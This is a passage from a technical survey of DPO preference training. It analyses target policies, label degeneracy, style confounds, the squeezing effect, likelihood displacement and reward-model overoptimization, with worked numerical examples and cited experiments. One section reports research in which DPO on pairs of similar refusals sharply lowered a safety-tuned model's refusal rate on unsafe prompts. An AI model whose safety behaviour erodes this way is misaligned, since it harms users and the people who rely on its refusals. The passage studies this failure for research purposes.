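Developers usually set beta much lower; Pan and colleagues use 0.1. A lower beta raises the density ratio to a higher power. With the answers laid out from 0 to 1 in order of score, as before, the SFT model has density 1 and best-of-n has density $nu^{n-1}$. Raising the ratio to the power $1/\beta$ gives a multiple of $u^{(n-1)/\beta}$, which is the shape of best-of-$m$ for

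$$m=1+\frac{n-1}{\beta}.$$

For a model that rarely gives the same response twice, DPO on best-of-4 pairs with a beta of 0.1 therefore aims for the best-of-31 policy. As scored by the reward model, that policy would beat the SFT model about 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that DPO is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the chosen responses". That conclusion follows when beta is 1, but at lower values the target policy is better than the chosen responses, at least by the reward model's scores. A real training run may stop far short of that target.

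The target becomes more extreme when the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch of four. C is the worst of four only if all four draws are C, which happens once in 10,000 batches. C is therefore about 3,400 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Even at a beta of 1, DPO's target policy gives C 98% of the probability.

| Target policy in the three-answer example | Beta | A | B | C |
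|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before training | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| RLHF optimum for rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| DPO: best-of-4 against a separate SFT draw | 1 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| DPO: best-of-4 against a separate SFT draw | 0.5 | 1% | 43% | 55% |
| DPO: best-of-4 against a separate SFT draw | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO: best-of-4 against worst of a separate four | 1 | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

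RLHF's target policy would be much milder because it depends on the size of the rewards, whereas the DPO rows, like best-of-n, depend only on their ranking.

The formula also works in reverse. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that if the chosen responses are plain samples from the reference policy, then the target policy $\pi^*$ and beta determine the distribution of rejected responses:

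$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

To reach the best-of-4 policy this way at a beta of 1, a developer would need rejected responses that are 93% A, 6% B and 1% C. So a developer can, in principle, use unselected samples as the chosen responses and select only among the rejected ones.

### Labels that are never reversed

Every DPO row in the table depends on pairs in which the worse answer won. When the rejected response is a separate SFT draw, it outscores the chosen one in about 10% of pairs. When it is the worst of a separate batch, this happens in about one pair in 300, and B beats C in one pair in 19,000. DPO has a finite target because of these reversals, although they look like errors and a filter such as *OffSeeker*'s removes them all.

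When each pair consists of the best and worst responses in a single batch, C may be preferred to B but B is never preferred to C, so the two responses in a pair are far from independent. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability whatever beta is. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. Trained on these pairs, the three-answer policy would move towards 100% C for as long as training continued.

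Human labels can have the same effect in small samples. If people prefer one response 80% of the time and the dataset has only one label for the pair, the observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Even with three labels, all three favour that response about half the time.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for pairs that share no responses and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Beta can slow convergence to the degenerate solution but cannot change that solution. Training in practice is close to this setting, because datasets usually contain one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters.

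How far the policy moves then depends mostly on when training stops. To predict a label with 99% confidence, the policy needs an implicit reward gap of 4.6. At a beta of 0.5, this requires multiplying the reference odds between the two responses by $e^{9.2}$, or about 10,000. At a beta of 0.1, the factor is $e^{46}$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this problem affects RLHF less because developers regularise the reward model. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference model.

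The density-ratio formula remains useful for real data because a language model generalises across prompts. The same pair of texts rarely appears twice, but features such as length, tone or the use of bullet points recur in thousands of pairs, sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one. The ratio for such a feature is therefore finite, and the model can learn it well before it memorises individual pairs.

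### Chosen responses from another model

Many developers take the chosen responses from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the model they are training. The independence assumption then fits well, because the two models generate their responses separately. But if the developer always labels the stronger model's response "chosen", the density ratio measures how typical a response is of one model compared with the other, and quality is only one of the differences between them.

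Suppose the other model nearly always writes in a certain style, say with a friendly opening line and a bulleted summary, and the SFT model almost never does. The other model also gives good answers twice as often as the SFT model. Assume that style and quality are independent within each model.

| | SFT model (rejected) | Other model (chosen) | Log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the style | 1% | 99% | 9.2 |
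| Is a good answer | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |

Responses in the other model's style are 99 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and responses without it are 1/99 as common, so their log-ratios differ by $\log(99\times 99)$, or 9.2. Good answers are twice as common among the chosen responses, and bad ones 0.57 times as common, so their log-ratios differ by $\log 3.5$, or 1.25. A bad answer in the other model's style therefore has an implicit reward 7.9 higher than a good answer without that style.

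At a beta of 1, the optimal policy is the other model's distribution, with 99% style and 60% good answers. At 0.5, it would omit the style about once in a million responses and give good answers 84% of the time. A real run may not reach that theoretical quality, because style alone identifies the chosen response in 98% of pairs, while the chosen response has the better answer in 42% and the worse one in 12%. DPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the current difference in implicit reward. Once the policy has learned half of the style gap, the weight on those 98% of pairs has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, which makes their signal about quality about 50 times weaker. Safety data can have the same weakness when the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

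A developer can remove most of the style term by balancing the sources. Let $a$ be the share of chosen responses that come from the other model, and $b$ its share of the rejected ones. If the style identifies the writer, the source contributes

$$\log\frac{a}{b}-\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

to the gap, on top of any difference between the chosen and rejected responses within each source. The expression is zero when $a=b$. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.81.

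Suppose a developer balances the dataset by having each model answer every prompt twice. The developer puts each model's better answer in a chosen pool and its worse answer in a rejected pool, then pairs the two pools at random within each prompt. Half the responses in each pool now have the style. Under the formula, a good answer has an implicit reward about 2.3 higher than a bad answer in the same style, while a response with the style has an implicit reward about 0.8 lower than an equally good response without it. This small penalty arises because 36% of the stronger model's rejected answers are good, compared with 9% of the SFT model's.

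Scoring the responses instead of labelling them by source also reduces the problem. If a reward model compared one answer from each model on quality alone and broke ties at random, the SFT model's answer would win 35% of the time, and style would predict the label less well.

### Fresh rejected responses and supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also study a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy writes new rejected responses throughout training. They prove that DPO then comes close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The proof starts from the gradient of the DPO loss,

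$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_l)-h_\theta(y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

and goes as follows:

1. While the implicit rewards are small, the sigmoid is close to one half for every pair.
2. With equal weights, the chosen responses contribute $\beta/2$ times the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning.
3. The rejected responses contribute nothing on average. They come from the policy itself, and $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$.
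4. The next term in the expansion of the sigmoid adds a weak pull towards the reference policy.

The result is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

At a beta of 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05.

The linear approximation is reliable early in training but less so later. If the log-probability of a 200-token response rises by 0.1 per token, its implicit reward rises by 2 at a beta of 0.1. When the reward gap grows from 0 to 2, the true weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, whereas the linear approximation gives zero.

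The density-ratio formula leads to nearly the same result without assuming small rewards. If the rejected responses come from the policy itself, $\pi$ takes the place of $\pi_l$, and solving for it gives

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

At a beta of 0.1, the exponents are 0.09 and 0.91, so the policy ends up close to the distribution of the chosen responses, which is also the target of fine-tuning. In the style example, it would use the style 98% of the time and give good answers 57% of the time. With rejected responses from the frozen SFT model, the same beta would push both figures towards 100%. Fresh rejected responses stop the policy from overshooting the chosen ones, which limits its use of the style but also its gains in answer quality.

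Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. The chosen responses were the best available for each prompt from a pool written by other models. The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO with fresh rejected responses raised it to 37.6%, and continued fine-tuning on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%, which is 93% of DPO's gain. With 4,603 prompts from the public dataset Open Assistant 2, DPO reached 19.0% and fine-tuning reached 18.7%. All figures are averages of three runs.

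The agreement is close, though probably not perfect. DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks, by less than one point in all but one of them. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the test compares their final results, not their gradients.

Fine-tuning did far better here than in the RSO experiments, where training on the best samples fell well short of DPO. One likely reason is that the RSO model imitated the best of its own answers, while Pan and colleagues had their model imitate the best answers of several other models, which could contain much that was new to it.

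### Chosen quality and the preference gap

Pan and colleagues argue that good chosen responses matter more than a large difference in quality within each pair, which many developers look for. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers, then varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

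| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the win rate by 10.7 points, and lowering the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised it by 2.9. Average reward changed less for the chosen responses (4.0) than for the rejected ones (5.3), so the gain per unit of reward was about five times as large for the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected responses get worse, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rose at every step.

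Changing only the chosen or only the rejected responses always changes the gap between them too. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six more UltraFeedback datasets. In two of these, they kept the chosen responses from another dataset and replaced the rejected ones.

| Average reward of chosen | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
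| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Win rates were consistently higher when the chosen responses were better. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With a similar gap, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap with chosen quality "held constant", but the datasets with the wider gap also had better chosen responses, so 1.4 and 0.8 are more reliable estimates of the gap's effect.

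The density-ratio formula can account for these results even though it gives the two distributions equal weight. Pan and colleagues explain that changes in the rejected distribution matter little where chosen responses are rare. If hardly any chosen response is incoherent, the ratio for incoherent text is already close to zero, so adding more such text to the rejected side changes almost nothing.

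The responses came from several models, so the tiers may differ in which model wrote them as well as in quality, and some of the benefit of "best" responses could come from imitating a particular model. Pan and colleagues cite the RS-DPO experiments as evidence that a random rejected response works about as well as the worst one, but the random choice did worse on MT-Bench.

### Probability on responses outside the data

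The density ratio is undefined for a response that appears on neither side of any pair, because it is zero divided by zero. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the consequences using an example with three possible responses and a single training pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
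| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$, which is lowest at $b=0$ for any $a>0$. The remaining probability, $1-a$, can go anywhere, including to a response $y_3$ that the reference policy would never give. PPO cannot produce a policy that gives $y_3$ a positive probability, because its objective includes a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, that is infinite for any such policy.

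Fisch and colleagues extend the point to larger datasets. When the pairs share no responses, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response more than zero. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset and almost none on the chosen ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) uses the same weakness to argue for a modified loss whose only optimum gives the chosen response a probability of 1.

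Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets a finite target for the log-ratio between the two responses in a pair instead of pushing it ever higher. Song and colleagues show that IPO still does not constrain the probability of an unseen response. If the target ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is 9 to 1, probabilities of 0.9 for $y_1$, 0.1 for $y_2$ and 0 for the unseen response satisfy it, and so do 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9.

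These examples show which policies the loss permits, but not that training produces them. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, using data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

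A gradient step on the DPO loss can change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. Pan and colleagues prove that the probability of such a response stays unchanged, but their proof updates each response's log-ratio separately and does not impose this constraint. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.5 and an unseen one 0.4, raising the chosen response's score by 1 and lowering the rejected response's score by 1 changes these probabilities to 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. If the chosen response starts at 0.5 and the rejected one at 0.1, the same step lowers the unseen response's probability from 0.40 to 0.22.

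## How training moves probability between likely and unlikely responses

For each pair, the DPO gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. Both pushes have the same weight, $\sigma(-g)$, where the gap $g$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on how likely the two responses are.

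The weight on each pair in the DPO gradient starts at one half and falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses. If training on other pairs drives the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses down to −2, the weight rises to 0.88. A low beta slows the fall. At a beta of 0.1, the weight is still 0.39 after the policy has shifted the odds a hundredfold towards the preferred response.

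### One step on three responses

The table again uses the policy with a separate score, or logit, for each response. It shows the effect of a step that raises the chosen response's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected response's by 1, both when the rejected response is likely and when it is very unlikely. It also shows the effect of lowering the rejected response's logit without raising the chosen one's.

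| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely rejected response** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After both pushes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| After the push down alone | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **Unlikely rejected response** | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| After both pushes | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 0.77 |
| After the push down alone | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.95 |

When training pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down by a small step $\delta$, the log-probability of an unseen response changes by $\delta(p_l-p_w)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It stays the same, as in the theorem by Pan and colleagues, only when the chosen and rejected responses are equally likely.

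For whole responses of realistic length, the theorem would still be nearly right, because both probabilities are negligible. But a language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, and single tokens commonly have probabilities such as 0.1 or 0.6. A step that changes the odds of a token also changes the probability of every unseen response that contains it at that point.

If each response has its own logit, a training step on the chosen response changes its log-probability by $\delta(1-p_w+p_l)$, which is always positive. In real language models, however, the chosen response often loses probability on such a step.

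### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes part of this loss to the push down on the rejected response. By itself, this push lowers the rejected response's logit by $1-p_l$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's own probability, so the most likely of them rises most. In the table's second case, the rejected response could lose at most 0.001 of probability, yet the chosen response lost half its probability because the unseen response's logit rose nine times as much as the chosen response's.

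Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in logistic regression. It is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely and the model strongly favours one alternative. Pushing down a likely rejected response does much less harm. In the table's first case, the push down alone slightly raises the probability of the chosen response.

When both pushes act on the same softmax, the push up cancels the effect exactly, because it lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. In a language model the cancellation is incomplete, because once the two responses differ by a token, the model predicts the rest of each from a different context, and the two pushes act on different predictions. How much a push in one context affects predictions in another depends on how similar the model's gradients are in the two.

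To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the original responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, and unrelated or scrambled text. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. Rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, so the models were still learning the preference.

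The missing probability went to the tokens that the models rated most likely. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. Most DPO runs are far shorter, often only one epoch, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

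They also tested the explanation by fine-tuning one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. They fine-tuned a baseline model on only the chosen responses.

| Epochs of DPO | Preferred to baseline by ChatGPT | Preferred to baseline by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

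Training on worse answers was slightly harmful at first but helped later, as the theory predicts, and the other responses lost probability more slowly. But the altered model was also trained on twice as many responses, which may explain some of the gain.

On this account, on-policy sampling helps because a model seldom assigns low probability to a response it has just written. It often does so for rejected responses from a weaker model or an old dataset. The weight on these pairs should fall and limit the damage, since the policy soon separates the chosen response from the rejected one. However, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, finds that the weight often falls too little to stop training from pushing down the probability of these "easy negatives".

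### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for any case in which the loss falls but the chosen responses become less likely on average. They looked for it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model answered with a single token whether it agreed. After fine-tuning the model on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The figures are the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

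| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
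| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "No" |

Moving probability from "Yes" to the same word with a space in front is harmless, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. This reversal happened when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

The cause lies in how a language model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. Suppose the token vectors had just one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between them, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. That is the direction of "Yes". A step of size 1 with the token vectors held fixed has this effect:

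| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to 46, so the loss falls as intended, but most of the lost probability goes to "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove the general result that a token gains more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes what they share, and the difference may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

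For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over all tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

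In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score.

### Similar pairs from the model itself

Sampling from the model doesn't prevent displacement and can make it more likely. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each unsafe prompt in a set, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The model was already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and a reward model chose the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

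Training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models caused no such fall, and the chosen responses became more likely. Outside samples aren't safer in general, though, because refusal rates also rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score low. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate.

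A rejected response should therefore be reasonably likely under the policy, to limit the squeezing effect, and differ from the chosen response in more than detail, to limit the similarity problem. Two responses sampled from the same model usually meet the first condition but often fail the second. Sampling more responses and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring may help, but a reward gap doesn't guarantee that the two differ in substance, because a reward model can give two refusals quite different scores.

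There is also a more general argument that displacement is unavoidable. As *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it, the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability equals a KL divergence with a minus sign, and so cannot be positive. The algebra is correct if the chosen responses are distributed like the reference policy's own output:

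$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

If the reference already gives the chosen responses as often as they occur in the data, any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. This is roughly the situation after thorough fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning before DPO made the decline worse. With rejection sampling, the chosen responses do not match the reference's distribution, so moving away from it can make them more likely. In the earlier three-answer example, moving the policy from the SFT distribution to the best-of-4 distribution would raise the log-probability of the best-of-4 answers by 0.52 on average.

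### Crossing the sources of chosen and rejected responses

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) varied the source of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, on about 5,800 pairs of solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The on-policy chosen and rejected responses were the best and worst of eight attempts by the model, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy chosen responses were MATH's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on 2,000 problems from MATH and 1,072 from SuperCLUE-Math. The last two columns give the percentage of answers with full marks.

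| Chosen | Rejected | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | no DPO | – | – | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| model | model | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| dataset | model | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| model | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| dataset | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

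For this model, Yan and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that any off-policy data weakens DPO. On MATH, all four versions beat the original, and the differences between them are within about one standard error. On SuperCLUE-Math, pairs with one response from the model and one from outside lowered the score by 5 to 7 points, but pairs with both from outside did as well as pairs with both from the model. When every correct answer is counted, however poor its working, pairs with both responses from outside did best on MATH, with 38.1% against 37.5%.

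The smaller Baichuan2-13B gives a clearer ranking. Its share of full marks on MATH rose from 6.0% before DPO to 7.9% with "on-policy" pairs, and fell to between 3.2% and 4.8% with the other types of pairs. On SuperCLUE-Math, it rose from 46.3% to 52.8% with "on-policy" pairs and fell to 39.5% with pairs taken wholly from outside sources. But the larger model wrote these "on-policy" responses. Yan and colleagues reuse them because, they say, the two models have nearly the same output distribution, yet the smaller model assigns them an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the larger model. The result may owe as much to the quality of the larger model's answers as to how close they are to the smaller model's own.

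In both models, the chosen responses lost probability only when the chosen and rejected responses both came from the Baichuan2 models. This setting also produced the highest or joint-highest share of full marks. A fall in the chosen responses' likelihood is therefore a poor sign of failure by itself, since the effect of training depends on which responses gain the probability.

Judging by the log-probabilities, DPO also responds much more strongly to a difference in source than to one in quality. If the solutions ran to 200 tokens, the average implicit reward gap at the paper's beta of 0.1 would be about 0.02 for pairs drawn only from the model, and 6.3 for pairs that set the model's answers against Qwen's. The policy barely separated the attempts GPT-4 had picked as the best and worst of eight, but it learned to distinguish its own answers from Qwen's almost perfectly.

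Yan and colleagues offer a theory for these patterns. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is $p_w/p_l$ times as large as the derivative for the chosen one, so it grows without bound as $p_l$ approaches zero. They infer that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. Much of this effect comes from measuring change in absolute probability, since a change of 0.001 is enormous for a response whose probability is 0.001. The derivatives with respect to log-probability are always equal and opposite, and the weight shrinks them together. Yan and colleagues also report in their appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size for both responses.

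Their small simulation has a related weakness. A network chooses among ten responses, and each response starts with a probability of 0.12 if it stands for an on-policy sample and 0.02 if it stands for an off-policy one. DPO first raised the probability of the chosen responses, then lowered it as the unseen responses gained probability. This pattern was mildest when all the data was on-policy. But if all eight responses in the data start at 0.02, the two unseen ones must share the remaining 84% of the probability, so the off-policy setting favours unseen responses before training begins.

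### Good responses that the reference rarely gives

Lowering the probability of some responses also has benefits. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on problems ranging from simple choices among a few options to fine-tuning full language models. Methods that sampled from the current policy, or that lowered the probability of some responses, generally beat methods that only imitated good responses from a fixed dataset.

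They explain this by the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives. Imitation is mode-covering because it penalises the policy for missing any good response in the data, so the policy has to spread its probability over all of them. A mode-seeking objective mainly penalises the policy for giving bad responses. The policy can then concentrate its probability on a few good ones, and Tajwar and colleagues show that it does so faster. Squeezing is the harmful form of this concentration, in which probability moves to responses that were already likely, whether or not they are good.

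The timing of the push down may matter too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two pushes separately during DPO. On prompts unlike the training data, the push up helped early in training while the push down counteracted it. The push down began to help later in training.

According to Tajwar and colleagues, on-policy sampling, which draws new responses from the current policy, is generally worthwhile when the reference policy gives good responses little probability. If the reference policy already produces good responses often, imitating fixed data can be enough.

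Suppose that an SFT model's answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and that the reward rises with length up to 200 words. Only one answer in 3.5 million reaches that length, so a dataset sampled once will not contain any. The best of four answers averages about 121 words. If the model learns to write answers of that length, with the same spread, and the developer samples again, the best of four averages about 141 words. Five such rounds bring the average to about 200. DPO can also go beyond its data without new samples, because training on pairs in which the longer answer is preferred can make the model favour even longer answers. But those pairs contain no information about the reward levelling off at 200 words. Resampling would not reach 200 words if every answer between 100 and 200 words scored badly, because each round relies on slightly longer answers scoring better.

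### Does the gradient vanish for unlikely chosen responses?

*P²-DPO* makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference policy would almost never give. It argues that as the reference probability goes to zero, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the implicit reward go to infinity, so the weight on the pair vanishes.

This holds the policy's probability fixed while the reference's shrinks. At the first step the two probabilities are equal, however small, so their ratio is 1 and the weight is one half. The upward push is then, if anything, stronger than usual, because it raises the logit of a token with probability 0.01 by 0.99 units and that of a token with probability 0.5 by only 0.5.

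The weight does shrink later, and Yan and colleagues' figures indicate roughly when. Baichuan2-33B gave the dataset's solutions about 1.08 less log-probability per token than its own rejected answers, a difference of 216 over 200 tokens. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen response's implicit reward would have to reach about 22 to close that difference. But the weight falls to 0.01 once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 4.6. The policy reaches that gap after covering a fifth of the distance, even if the rejected response's probability doesn't change. In the actual run, the chosen responses covered about 15% of the distance while the rejected ones became less likely, which produced a total gap of roughly 4.6.

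The policy learns from unlikely chosen responses, but it stops long before it would write them itself, because by then it separates the pair almost perfectly. A lower beta lets it learn from them for longer. At a beta of 0.01, the pair would still have a weight of 0.10 even if the policy became likely to write the chosen response itself.

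## Selecting harder: more samples and reward model errors

Sampling more responses per prompt raises the score of the best one, but scores only estimate quality, so keeping the highest of many favours responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model may also have learned from other models' responses, and its errors can grow on responses unlike its training data. This mismatch is a second distribution shift, separate from the gap between the sampled responses and the policy that DPO trains.

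### Why the highest score overstates quality

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus noise, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of a response with score $s$ in this case as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

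With equal variances, that is half the score. As the number of samples grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more, but its quality still rises. This kind of noise therefore makes harder selection inefficient but never harmful.

Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the reward model scores responses exactly, except for the one in 100 that contains a flaw, such as an invented source. It scores these flawed responses above all others, but their true quality is −1. The table shows averages for the highest-scoring response in both cases.

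| Samples | Score, normal noise | Quality, normal noise | Prompts where a flawed response wins | Quality, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 18% | 1.3 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 45% | 0.8 |
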